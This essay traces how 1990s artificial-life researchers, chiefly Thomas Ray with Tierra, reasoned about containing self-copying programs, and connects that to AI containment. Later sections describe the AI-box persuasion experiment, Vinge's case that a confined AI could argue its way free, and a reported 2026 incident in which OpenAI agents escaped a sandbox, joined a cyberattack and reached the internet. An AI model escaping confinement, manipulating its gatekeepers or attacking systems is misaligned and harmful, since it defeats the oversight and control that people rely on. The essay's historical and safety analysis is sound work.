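# Safety thinking in 1990s artificial life and what it anticipated about AI risk

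## What artificial life was and where its researchers argued

Artificial life is the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. Most are computer programs, though some researchers build robots or work with chemicals. The computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the field's first meeting, a five-day workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in September 1987. Over the next decade, researchers in the field argued about whether programs that copy themselves could escape the machines that held them, whether anyone should release such programs on purpose, how far people can steer evolution once it has started, and whether artificial beings will one day replace humans. AI safety researchers now ask versions of the same questions.

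All known organisms share carbon chemistry and a common descent, so biologists have in effect one example of life and cannot tell which of its features are essential to life and which are accidents of Earth's history. Langton's *Artificial Life*, an essay on the field's purpose, proposed to address this problem by making further examples in computers, and so to study "life-as-it-could-be". The proposal rests on a claim he had made in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* in spring 1988, that life is a property of how matter is organised. On this view, if an organism's molecules were replaced with other parts that stood in the same relations to each other, the result would be just as alive.

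*Artificial Life II Conference Report* (Yaeger, 1990) records that at the second conference, in February 1990, the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the claim that a computer model can help people understand life from the claim that a model can be alive. Researchers could accept the first claim without the second. Larry Yaeger worked for Apple and attended both meetings. Most of the safety questions do not depend on whether a model is alive, because a program that fills a network with copies of itself does the same harm either way.

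Artificial life researchers worked from the bottom up. They wrote simple rules for many small parts, let the parts interact, and watched what the whole did. Craig Reynolds's "boids", simulated birds at the 1987 workshop, each followed a few rules about avoiding obstacles and staying near their neighbours without hitting them. The birds flocked, although no rule described a flock. In one run, without anyone having planned it, the flock split to pass a pillar, and one bird hit the pillar, fluttered and then struggled along behind.

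Surprises like these drew researchers to the field, but they were also uncomfortable. In his essay, Langton recalled Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will halt, and later extensions of that proof to every non-trivial question about what a program will do. He concluded that the only way to learn how some machines behave is to run them. The theorems leave room for proofs about particular programs, but a researcher who breeds thousands of programs seldom has such a proof and has to run them to find out what they do.

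In the 1988 article Langton considered the consequences of creating life. He wrote that humanity had gained the power to extinguish life by the middle of the century and would be able to create it by the end, and that it was hard to tell which was the heavier responsibility. He thought the effects were unpredictable in principle, but that "if we make changes, we are responsible for the consequences". Several of the questions he then listed concern duties towards artificial creatures, such as what could justify switching them off. The only remedy he proposed was honest and open discussion. At the 1990 conference he explained that he wanted openness because the first workshop had met at the birthplace of nuclear weapons. He said the makers of those weapons had worked in secret, for a military purpose and without regard to the consequences, and that he had meant the new field to do the opposite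 in all three respects.

Attendance at artificial life conferences grew quickly. Yaeger put it at about 160 in 1987 and about 340 at the second conference, held in Santa Fe from 5 to 9 February 1990, which also drew a good number of journalists. One of them, Kelly (1990), put the number of researchers at 200 in *Perpetual Novelty*. Yaeger had the list of attendees, so his higher figure is probably right.

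### The basic concepts

A self-replicator is any program or machine that brings about copies of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could do this, and Langton retold the reasoning. In the thought experiment, a machine floats on a pond among loose parts and can build whatever a description specifies. Given a description of itself, it builds a second machine, but the second machine has no description and can build nothing further. Von Neumann therefore added a copier, which duplicates the description and attaches the duplicate to the offspring. The builder follows the description as instructions, while the copier reproduces it as plain data. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

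Langton made a far smaller replicator than von Neumann's, a loop shaped like the letter Q. It runs in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes its state by a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The loop needed eight possible states per cell where von Neumann's design needed 29, partly because Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build any structure, not only copies of itself. The loops replicate without evolving because each copy is identical to the original. Evolution also requires heritable differences between copies, and some variants must leave more copies than others.

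In artificial selection, a person decides which variants leave more copies. The biologist Richard Dawkins showed an example at the 1987 workshop, a program called Biomorphs that draws a set of slightly different stick creatures, lets the user pick a favourite, and breeds from that one. John Holland's Echo, new in 1990, used natural selection, in which nobody picks. Its world is a grid with fountains that supply a few kinds of resource, labelled a, b and c, and its creatures' genes are strings of the same letters. A creature reproduces once it has gathered enough letters to copy its own genes. When Holland let the creatures do nothing but gather, the shortest genes won because they needed the fewest letters to copy. The evolution became complex only after he let the creatures attack one another. Kelly warned that the terms can mislead, because artificial selection can act on real animals,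 as in pigeon breeding, and Holland wanted natural selection to act on artificial ones.

Most experimenters took a middle course and wrote a fitness function, a rule that scores each program and so decides which ones reproduce. David Jefferson and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), evolved simulated ants to follow a winding trail. An ant's score, from 0 to 89, was the amount of trail it covered in a fixed number of steps. Only the top 1 to 10 per cent of each generation bred, with small random changes to their genes. Yaeger reported that the first, random generation reached 58. Ants controlled by small neural networks produced a perfect scorer after 50 to 100 generations, and ants controlled by a simple table of states and transitions had one by the 200th. The score rewarded success on one trail, and the ants acquired little beyond that. When Jefferson's group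 moved the evolved ants to a different trail, they improved more slowly than a fresh random population did.

Two terms from current AI research concern the same gap between what a designer measures and what the designer wants. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a measure or rule while missing its purpose, as an ant would if it scored 89 through a fault in the counter without following the trail. Jefferson's ants did follow the trail, so their failure to generalise was a different fault.

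Finally, open-ended evolution keeps producing new forms without settling or being steered to a fixed goal. Jefferson showed a simulated world of foxes, rabbits and cabbages in which natural selection worked, but only among genes that the programmer had listed beforehand. Dawkins admitted that Biomorphs had the same limit. Yaeger (1987), in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, reported that participants said an open-ended system was needed but that no one could suggest how to build one. In his summary of the workshop, Langton suggested that the standard of fitness should itself emerge from the interactions inside the simulated world.

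Kristian Lindgren's 1990 experiment is a small example of what the researchers were looking for. Pairs of programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The simulation occasionally reversed a move at random. A program's genes listed its reply to every possible recent history, so remembering one move took two genes and remembering three took eight. A rare mutation doubled the list, which made room for more memory but didn't change the program's play at first.

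From roughly generation 1,000 to generation 5,000, the population held steady, with about 60 per cent copying the opponent's last move and 40 per cent doing the opposite. It then became unstable, settled into a new balance at around generation 12,000, became unstable again, and reached another balance at around generation 30,000. No balance proved permanent for as long as Lindgren ran the simulation. The novelty was still limited, because the programs could grow longer and subtler but remained strategies for one game.

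### Core War and the Morris worm

Core War is a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated memory. A. K. Dewdney introduced it to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column in 1984. Two players each write a short program in a simplified machine language, and a referee program places both in a ring of several thousand numbered memory cells. The programs then take turns executing one instruction at a time. Because the memory does not distinguish instructions from data, either program can overwrite the other, and a program loses when it reaches a cell that it cannot execute. The simplest program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell and so moves around the ring. Dwarf, which is four lines long, writes a blank into every fifth cell until it hits something.

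The 1987 workshop had two talks on the game. In his captions to Langton's article, Kevin Kelly credited the game's first battle to James Hauser and Bill Buckley, who demonstrated it at the workshop, but Yaeger traced the game to Dewdney's column, published three years earlier. Kelly also noted that short programs tended to beat long ones because they ran faster.

Core War programs can replicate but do not evolve, because people rewrite them between matches. Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos tried to produce evolution with the game's instruction set by limiting the energy available for running instructions and adding mutation. He never obtained a self-sustaining organism from a random soup of instructions, but a starting arrangement made by hand produced waves in which one instruction after another became dominant. Thomas Ray's Tierra, which did evolve self-copying programs in a simulated computer,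 was first shown at the same 1990 conference. In all these systems, programs fought and reproduced inside a simulated memory, and their instructions gave them no means of acting on anything outside it.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had released a program without that limit onto the internet. It was a worm, a program that travels from machine to machine by itself. It got into computers running certain versions of the Unix operating system by exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup software, guessing passwords, and logging in from machines that others accepted without a password. It had no instructions to delete anything. On arrival it checked whether a copy was already running, and if so, one of the two would normally quit. Morris foresaw that administrators might fake such a copy to keep the worm out, so he had it ignore the check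 one time in seven. That rate was much too high, and copies accumulated until machines could do little else. By the usual rough estimate, the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

The worm's damage came from copying, without any mutation or evolution, and from one badly chosen number in a program that its author apparently wanted to spread quietly. Artificial-life researchers could hardly have missed the case. A jury convicted Morris on 22 January 1990, two weeks before the second conference opened in Santa Fe. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who had published an analysis of the worm within weeks of its release, spoke at the conference. Yaeger wrote down the terms Spafford defined there: a worm runs on its own, a virus must insert itself into another program to run, and a "bacterium" multiplies on a single machine until it exhausts some resource.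 Morris's program moved between machines as a worm and overloaded them much as a bacterium would. The conference also held a panel on whether computer viruses are alive.

Langton treated the existence of such programs as an argument for research. Kelly recorded his reasons for studying artificial life, one of which was that it is going to be with us anyway, as computer viruses already showed.

### Where the arguments took place

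The formal record is well preserved. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *ALIFE 1987*, lists the workshop's proceedings as a book published by Addison-Wesley in 1989. Addison-Wesley also published the second conference's papers in 1991, including a forecast by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin of machines that redesign themselves. A journal, *Artificial Life*, followed with an issue for fall 1993 and winter 1994. The spoken record is less well preserved. Yaeger filmed about 29 hours of the 1987 workshop and edited 12 of them for colleagues, but in April 1996 he added to his 1987 notes that he could no longer supply copies.

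Day-to-day discussion took place by email. Researchers at UCLA ran an artificial-life mailing list, which *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* (Dubey, Crabbe and Kantrowitz, 2003) still listed as active. *Artificial Life and Complex Systems* (Kanada, 1994), a catalogue of links updated until 1997, included an archive of the list's digest. Web searches no longer turn up a copy, though the Internet Archive may hold one. The missing archive is the most serious gap, because a mailing list is where one would expect researchers to try out worries they did not put into a paper.

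The newsgroup comp.ai.alife was open to anyone on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predated web forums. The directory entry *comp.ai.alife*, from about the end of 1995, estimates 12,000 readers and 177 messages a month. *Frequently Asked Questions for comp.ai.alife* (Brown, 1995) listed two archives, at Carnegie Mellon University and the California Institute of Technology. Google Groups now hosts old Usenet posts, including Brown's. A third venue opened in March 1994, when *Artificial Life Online* (Langton, 1994) announced a server at the Santa Fe Institute with about 40 newsgroups of its own. Those groups were local to that server, so a Usenet archive would not normally have included them.

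Two other forums were the RISKS digest and the Tierra workshops. In the RISKS digest, programmers and security specialists from outside the field report and argue about the dangers of computing. The computer scientist Peter Neumann has moderated it since 1985, and its back issues are online. The Tierra workshops were small meetings about Ray's system and his plans for it.

Journalists recorded much of the rest. Kelly covered both conferences for *Whole Earth Review*. The magazine's fall 1992 issue (Whole Earth Review, 1992), which can still be downloaded, carried "Artificial Life" and "A-Life Nightmare" by Steven Levy, who also published a book on the field that year. These accounts preserve hallway talk and audience questions that the proceedings leave out, but their details need checking against each other. For example, from the same talk by Spafford, Yaeger recorded a figure of about 405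 known viruses on personal computers, while Kelly recorded a little over 115.

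## Confining evolving programs to a virtual machine

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware who had studied rain forests for fifteen years, first planned to evolve self-copying programs on a real computer. That was a few months before he took Tierra to the Santa Fe conference. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) traced the idea to an evening around 1980 at the Cambridge Go Club, where a player from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory told him that a program could copy itself. Ray immediately thought that adding mutation should produce evolution, but he knew nothing about computers. He returned to the idea in the late 1980s, after buying a laptop and a debugger, a tool that let him watch the contents of memory change as a program ran.

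The programs would consist of machine code, the instructions a processor executes directly, and would compete for space in the computer's main memory. Levy, whose account in *Whole Earth Review* is the main source for the precautions, wrote that Ray meant to use an isolated personal computer. Ray would label it "containment facility" and fix metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port, the socket through which it could exchange data with other machines. Levy objected that someone could still carry the programs out, through negligence or sabotage, to the university's shared mainframes and from there to the international networks. Unlike the Morris worm, which stayed the same as it spread, Ray's programs would keep mutating, and every attempt to delete them would leave behind those hardest to delete, much as spraying DDT left resistant insects.

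In October 1989 Ray visited the artificial life group at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute. Levy reports that Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested there that Ray change his plan: he could invent a computer, simulate it on a real one, and write his organisms in the invented machine's language. This was possible because Turing had shown that any digital computer can imitate any other. If someone carried an organism out on a disk, its code would not work.

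Ray remembered the visit differently. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that Langton, Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest were sceptical because ordinary machine code is brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks it. He mentioned no conversation about escape. The accounts are compatible, since Ray gave both reasons in his technical paper on Tierra, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He called the danger of evolving worms the "most urgent" reason for a virtual machine, and added that a simulated computer would outlive any particular hardware. He then wrote that both points might be moot, because real machine code might be too brittle to evolve at all. A virtual machine also solved the problems of hardware and brittleness, so it is hard to tell how much the worry about safety changed his mind.

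### How Tierra worked

Ray wrote the first version of Tierra in about two months. It gave every organism its own simulated processor, with a few slots for numbers, a ten-word stack for temporary storage, and a pointer to the next instruction. The organisms shared a block of the real computer's memory that Ray called the soup. The soup usually held about 60,000 instructions, each taking up one byte.

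Each run started with a single organism, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. Ray had written it to debug the simulator, and it could only copy itself. Forty-eight of the instructions had no effect when executed but served, in groups of four, as markers that the ancestor searched for to locate parts of its own code. It found the markers at its beginning and end and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then requested a block of memory of that length, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and executed the instruction DIVIDE, which gave the new organism its own processor. The first copy took 839 executed instructions. Each later copy took 813, because the ancestor did not measure itself again.

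An organism could write only to its own block of memory and to the block that would become its daughter, so it could not overwrite a neighbour as a Core War program can. But it could read and execute any code in the soup. Within the first few million instructions of a run, parasites typically appeared that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's.

The real computer had one processor for several hundred organisms, so Tierra kept them in a circular queue and let each execute a short run of instructions in turn. A newborn joined the queue just ahead of its mother, which put it last in line. Ray could make the length of a turn proportional to the organism's size raised to a power. With a power of 1, an organism twice as long executed twice as many instructions per turn, and size alone brought no advantage. A higher power favoured long organisms and a lower one favoured short ones.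 This setting was the nearest thing Tierra had to a fitness function, though no rule scored the organisms on what they did.

Without deaths, the soup would have filled up and reproduction would have stopped. The ancestor had about 375 descendants after some 400,000 instructions, or roughly two minutes on Ray's laptop, and by then they and their unfinished daughters occupied 80 per cent of the memory. At that point a routine called the reaper began removing organisms from the top of a second queue, which newborns joined at the bottom. An organism generally moved up a place when it executed an instruction that produced an error, and it could move down by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore died early, and most of the others died as they aged. The reaper took away an organism's processor and its claim to its memory, but the dead code stayed in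 the soup until something overwrote it.

Ray built three kinds of random change into Tierra. The system flipped one bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executed, so that even a perfect replicator would eventually break. It flipped bits more often during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an organism of 80 instructions, that is one copying error in every 12 to 31 daughters. Tierra also occasionally executed instructions slightly wrongly, so that an instruction to add one to a number might add two or nothing.

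Ray later tried to stop evolution by switching mutation off, but the organisms kept evolving. Parasites copied imperfectly and moved pieces of code between organisms, which supplied enough variation. He wrote that he "was no longer in control". He had lost some control over what happened inside the simulation, but it still confined the organisms.

Ray had expected to spend years improving the design, but after he first ran the ancestor freely, on the night of 3 January 1990, he never had to write a second organism.

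### The argument that the organisms are only data

Ray argued briefly in the technical paper that this arrangement was safe. A program acts on a computer only when a processor executes it, and a processor can execute only its own machine language. Tierra's organisms consisted of instructions for a processor that existed only inside Tierra, so on a real computer they would be "nothing more than data", no more threatening than a word processor's text file.

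He wanted to avoid the danger that real machine code, if it evolved by natural selection, might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Virus scanners of the period mostly looked for stretches of known code, and a population of this kind would have no fixed code for them to find.

In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) claimed "absolute security" for the design but also played down the danger. He wrote that nobody could evolve programs on a conventional computer without modifying it considerably. Such programs might spread like a virus to other computers of the same kind, but they would probably not evolve or even reproduce there unless someone had modified those machines in the same way. If he was right, Levy's picture of ever-hardier programs loose on the networks was improbable. The virtual machine was still a sensible precaution, since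 nobody in 1989 had tried the experiment. It ran much more slowly than a real computer, but it gave Ray a machine language designed for evolution.

### Whether researchers followed a rule

In their 1990 forecast, *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, Farmer and Belin presented confinement as standard practice. They were discussing VENUS, Steen Rasmussen's attempt to produce evolution with Core War's instruction set, rather than Tierra. They wrote that VENUS's organisms could not possibly escape into the computer's operating system because they lived in a highly specialised environment, and that "all responsible researchers" in artificial life followed such a protocol.

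Farmer and Belin gave no evidence for this claim. They cited no written rule and named nobody who had adopted one, and the only procedure they described was the use of a specialised environment. The word "responsible" also makes the claim hard to disprove, because they could have called any exception irresponsible.

Most researchers probably did work this way, though not for safety reasons. Langton's loops, Dawkins's Biomorphs and Holland's Echo ran in simulated worlds because their makers wanted to choose the rules of those worlds. They would have been confined even if nobody had worried about escape. Better evidence for a confinement rule would be a case in which a researcher changed an experiment to comply with it.

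Ray is the best candidate. In the autumn of 1989 he was planning to isolate the computer but not to use a virtual machine, which counts against "all". If Levy's account is right, he changed the plan partly on Farmer and Langton's advice, so Farmer had recently been passing the rule on in person. Ray then wrote in print that the danger "argues strongly" for evolving programs only on virtual computers. This is good evidence of an informal understanding among a few people who knew one another in New Mexico, but it does not show that anyone enforced the understanding or that it reached students and hobbyists. Farmer and Belin also did not expect it to prevent what Ray feared, since they thought that someone would eventually create a computer virus with a robust capacity to evolve.

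### Testing the premises

Ray's argument holds only if the simulator has no flaw that an organism could exploit and does not itself evolve. It also requires that nobody translate the organisms into real machine code, and that the organisms' output not affect people in a way that could have the same result as an escape.

Ray never proved that the simulator was free of flaws, and "absolute security" would require such a proof. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw, called VENOM, that had been in widely used virtualisation software since 2004. It could have let a program inside a virtual machine run code on the real machine.

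Ray's favourite comparison shows the same weakness. In *Containment*, part of a proposal for a networked version of Tierra, Ray (1995) likened the simulator to a mail program. He wrote that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no trouble on the network because they are just data. But data is harmless only if the program handling it has no exploitable flaws, and in 1988 the Morris worm had spread partly through a flaw in mail software.

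In practice, Tierra was safe in large part because an organism could have done little with a flaw in the simulator. Selection favored organisms that left copies of themselves in the soup. An organism that triggered a fault and crashed the simulator would have ended its own run. One that somehow spilled its code into the rest of the computer's memory would have left Tierran instructions where no processor could execute them. Turning that accident into a working program on the real machine would have taken many more steps, and the early ones would have brought the organism no extra descendants. Mutation and selection cannot plan through steps that bring no immediate reward, as a human attacker who understands both machines can.

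Ray stated outright the second premise, that the simulation software "does not evolve". This was literally true, because Tierra flipped bits only in the soup. But Ray himself redesigned the simulator, and he offered the software to anyone "interested in playing god". The premise therefore also depends on what programmers do to the simulator. One of them could have removed much of the containment in an afternoon by adding an instruction for reading and writing the real computer's files.

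Levy wrote that the organisms' code would not work if someone tried to liberate them. That is true if someone merely copies the code to another machine, but not if they translate it. Ray had already translated a program in the opposite direction. He wrote his first self-copying program for a real computer and then rewrote it in Tierra's language.

Ray also had a motive for bringing code out of the virtual machine. In one set of experiments, freely evolving organisms made their algorithms 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. Ray proposed inserting pieces of ordinary application software into organisms so that evolution would improve those too. IBM, which was interested in applying his methods to parallel computers, awarded him a $15,000 prize. But software that evolves in a virtual machine has no commercial value until somebody converts it to run on a real one. Converting the organisms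 of 1990 would have added little danger, because a competent programmer could write a small self-copying program from scratch. The danger would have grown as Ray got closer to his goal of evolving multicellular organisms with nervous systems. He thought intelligence would be "the next step".

Ray hardly needed to state the premise about people, because his organisms produced nothing addressed to anyone. He followed them on a chart with a bar for each size of organism, and he could inspect their code in a stored collection. Tierra still attracted interest. Delaware ecologists who had once refused him tenure spent hours in his office watching the bars, and users elsewhere could run the system on their own machines. This attention gave no organism an advantage over another, because Tierra did not reward organisms for interesting Ray. Biomorphs rewards creatures for appealing to a human observer,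 since the user picks which one breeds. Selecting far more capable programs by how people responded to them would mean selecting for influence over people, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Language-model agents and the AI box

A language model's output is only data in Ray's sense, but developers build agents by surrounding the model with software that executes some of that output as commands. Agents write in programming languages that ordinary computers run, and they write in English to people who may do what the text suggests. Developers can still put an agent inside a virtual machine, but the machine usually simulates a standard computer, because the agent is supposed to learn to use one. Any code that gets out will therefore work outside. An agent can also plan, which removes the protection that blind mutation gave Tierra.

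People who expected machines to match or surpass human intelligence noticed early that the people reading a confined machine's output were a weak point. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement was impractical. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over what felt like years, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally bring freedom. The escape depends on the masters taking the advice, but the prisoner is of no use to them if they don't.

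In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, acted out the problem in his AI-box experiment. He played a confined AI in a typed conversation, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who only had to keep refusing to let it out. The first two volunteers both let him out, which a flawless simulator would not have prevented. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can examine what persuaded them, and two people playing a game with nothing dangerous in the box are weak evidence of how real guards would behave.

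Recent containment failures at OpenAI have come through software. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that in July thousands of the company's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task reached a public chatbot, though it should have had no live internet access.

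OpenAI, much like Ray, had relied on an argument that rested on assumptions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends that developers work towards a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks of a training run. In a statement included in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its own safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The September incident showed that the first assumption was false. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says the pause ended on 1 October.

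The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development. Ray and his advisers had worried about this stage too, because his organisms could have done damage before he published anything about them.

OpenAI's new measures bring its training environment somewhat closer to Tierra. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would lose internet access during training. OpenAI added in November that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Ray planned for neither, because he considered his barrier complete. OpenAI now assumes that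 its barrier may have holes and tries to find them first. That assumption is sounder for a system that can look for holes itself.

Confinement also limits OpenAI more than it limited Ray. His organisms did everything he wanted inside the soup, at least at first. A company that trains agents offline eventually has to connect them to the internet, because its customers want them to work there.

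## The plan to let digital organisms evolve across the internet

By 1993 Ray wanted his organisms to evolve further than they could on one computer. Runs of Tierra soon produced parasites and defences against them, but eventually nothing new appeared. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) blamed the environment. On a single machine, a program of twenty to sixty bytes will beat a more complex one, because the longer program takes more time to copy and gains nothing from its extra abilities.

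Ray modeled his plan on the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, when large animals with nervous systems appeared abruptly after some three billion years of single-celled life. He thought digital organisms might make a similar jump if they lived somewhere large, varied and changeable, such as the internet. Slack, in *Virtual Evolution* (1994), reported Ray's estimate that a single computer offering enough complexity would cost 300 million dollars. Ray proposed instead to use spare processing time on thousands of volunteers' machines. He called the result a digital reserve, and he was also trying to protect a rain forest reserve in northern Costa Rica at the time.

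Ray had taken leave from Delaware to work on the project at ATR, a laboratory in Kyoto that the Japanese telecommunications industry supported, partly in the hope that some of the organisms would be marketable. He thought their most obvious use would be as agents that worked on networks by themselves, but he did not want to steer evolution towards a particular product from the start. He argued that nobody who knew only algae could have imagined corn, let alone bred algae into it, so people should let evolution run and then look through the results for something useful. Biologists would capture promising organisms and breed them in laboratories. Before selling one, a company would "neuter" it so that it could not reproduce, and run it where no mutations occurred.

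The proposal also mentions that a company might translate a neutered organism into code that runs directly on its customers' computers, to make it faster. That would have removed the barrier that Ray's safety argument relied on, so safety would have depended on the neutering instead. The proposal doesn't explain how anyone would check that an evolved program, which nobody had written and few people could read, had lost the ability to copy itself.

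### How the organisms would travel

Agnès Charrel, a French engineering student, worked on the first network code at ATR between August 1994 and January 1995. In *Tierra Network Version*, Charrel (1995) described the network version as a virtual computer network running on a real one. Each volunteer would download and install the Tierra program, which would then act as a server, or node. When an organism executed an instruction to migrate or to send its daughter to another node, the server packed up the code and passed it to the server on that machine.

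An organism chose a destination by putting a number into one of its processor's slots. According to the project's *Network Tierra FAQ*, the server converted that number to the closest address on its list of participating machines and never used it directly as an internet address, so even a nonsensical request led to another Tierra server. The server software did not copy itself, mutate or travel.

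Ray expected the differences between machines to reward more complex behaviour. Tierra ran at the lowest priority, like a screen saver, and the version Ray (1998) described also stopped for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. Organisms would do best on machines whose owners were asleep, so Ray imagined them migrating around the planet to stay where it was night.

The organisms could look for such machines with an instruction called TPing, which returned data about another node, including how many instructions it executed per second and how many organisms it held. The organism that Ray wrote to start the network runs divided a node's instructions per second by its number of organisms. A node executing 9,900 instructions per second for 237 organisms gives each about 42, while one executing 7,874 for 110 organisms gives each about 72, so it would send its daughter to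 the second node.

Ray did not know how much traffic the plan would generate. He promised hard limits on what each organism could send, to prevent mutants from "spewing to the net". If total traffic was still too high, he would charge organisms for network access, so that selection would favour those that used it less.

### Shimomura's security review

Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that supported the project, hired Tsutomu Shimomura of the San Diego Supercomputer Center to review the project's security. Shimomura had just become famous for tracking down the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick. He joined ten other people, most of them programmers working on Tierra or related systems, at the first Tierra workshop in 1995. Ray drafted the report of the meeting and revised it after eight participants commented. Shimomura was not one of them, so his views survive only as Ray and the others recorded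 them.

Shimomura began by separating three levels of security. A security policy sets out what people want a system to do and what they want to prevent. The design and the code express what its builders think it does. Testing shows what it really does, which is often hard to prove any other way. Ray had arranged for Shimomura to work at the level of testing, and seven institutions in Japan, Europe and the United States had offered a total of 130 machines so that he could experiment on a running network. But Shimomura "did not want to do this during the workshop", Ray wrote in *A network experiment* (1995). He also did not know Tierra in detail. The review was therefore an expert's discussion of the design, and nobody at the workshop tried to break the system.

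His main worry was that someone might want to use the network for their own purposes, since a large Tierra network would be a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world. That person could write an organism that reproduced better than the wild ones and also carried out part of a long calculation. Once released into the reserve, it would multiply and might even evolve to calculate better. The participants compared this to clearing a rain forest to plant bananas, or to grow cocaine if the calculation was meant to break codes, which many volunteers would object to helping with.

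Shimomura also noticed that TPing leaked information about volunteers. Tierra ran only when a machine had time to spare, so its speed showed roughly how busy the user was, and anyone who could read the speed could work out when the user was at their desk. Ray later made this leak worse by having Tierra stop at every keystroke to avoid disturbing users. A speed of zero then usually meant that someone had used the machine within the past few minutes. Ray (1998), in *Results*, plotted the speed of one computer in Santa Fe over twenty-four hours, and the chart also shows when its user was working.

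The participants decided that Tierra's documentation should describe the hijacking and the leak so that volunteers could judge for themselves. They saw no need to document risks that Tierra shared with other network software.

### Would selection remove a hijacker's code?

Ray thought the hijacking would fail without intervention. He argued that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild; bananas planted in a rain forest, for example, die. An organism that carried extra code for somebody's calculation would take longer to copy itself than one without it, so wild organisms or mutants that had lost the extra code would displace it.

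Some of the others disagreed. They thought a talented programmer could write an organism that competed well and kept its extra function, despite mutation, long enough to finish the job. They expected this to be difficult but thought somebody might try it for fun. Ray's argument about where selection eventually leads doesn't rule this out, because a hijacker needs the function to last only until it produces an answer.

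Ray then pointed out a way around his own objection. An attacker could set up false nodes that kept sending engineered organisms into the reserve as fast as selection removed them. Everyone agreed that this would let the attacker take over the space, though it might still not deliver the calculation. They proposed tools to detect such a flood. A single engineered organism would probably be impossible to spot unless the attacker's messages collecting the results formed a recognisable pattern.

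A year later Manor Askenazi tried to carry out the hijacking. Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, reported that Askenazi rejected the flood in favour of Shimomura's version, which he found more elegant. He planned to start with very fast replicators that carried no application code and would outcompete the wild organisms, then destroy themselves. He would then introduce slower organisms carrying the application into the empty soups, where they would have no competitors.

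The first stage failed because the replicators stopped destroying themselves. A mutation that broke the self-destruct code did an organism no harm and kept it alive in the soup while its relatives destroyed themselves. Its descendants inherited both the fast copying and the broken code. The more reliably the other replicators died, the more room the mutants had. Ray wrote that the self-destruct behaviour disappeared before the takeover was complete.

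This supports Ray's principle but doesn't settle the dispute, which was about application code rather than self-destruct behaviour. Application code was never properly tested. Self-destruction is also an extreme case, because it kills the organism, while a few hundred bytes of arithmetic would only slow its copying. A skilled programmer could also have tried to tie the application to reproduction, for example by making the copying routine depend on a number that the calculation produced, so that mutants that lost the calculation couldn't copy themselves. Ray described only one strategy and wrote that it had not worked "so far".

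### Escape and the comparison with electronic mail

The workshop spent little time on the danger outsiders asked about most, which was that the organisms would get loose on the internet. The participants unanimously agreed that this was not realistic, because the organisms were confined to a virtual network of virtual machines, and they compared the idea to the films *Terminator 2* and *Jurassic Park*. Langton had been more cautious in his introduction to the proceedings of the 1990 conference. *WebAL Comes of Age*, a review of artificial life on the web by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, quotes his warning that the field's work could have "devastating consequences in the real world" if researchers let its products escape into networks or the biosphere.

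A unanimous vote of eleven people, most of whom wanted the project to go ahead, is not strong evidence. Shimomura's agreement, if the report is accurate, counts for more, but he had not tested the design. The better reason to believe them is that organisms written for an imaginary processor, as described in the previous section, could do very little on a real one even if they reached it.

In *Containment*, Ray offered the reassurance that organisms passing between Tierra servers would be as harmless as email messages. Calling messages "just data" was fair for plain text. But in the summer of 1995, a few months after Ray made the comparison, a virus called Concept began to spread inside Microsoft Word documents, which could contain small programs called macros and which people were starting to email to one another.

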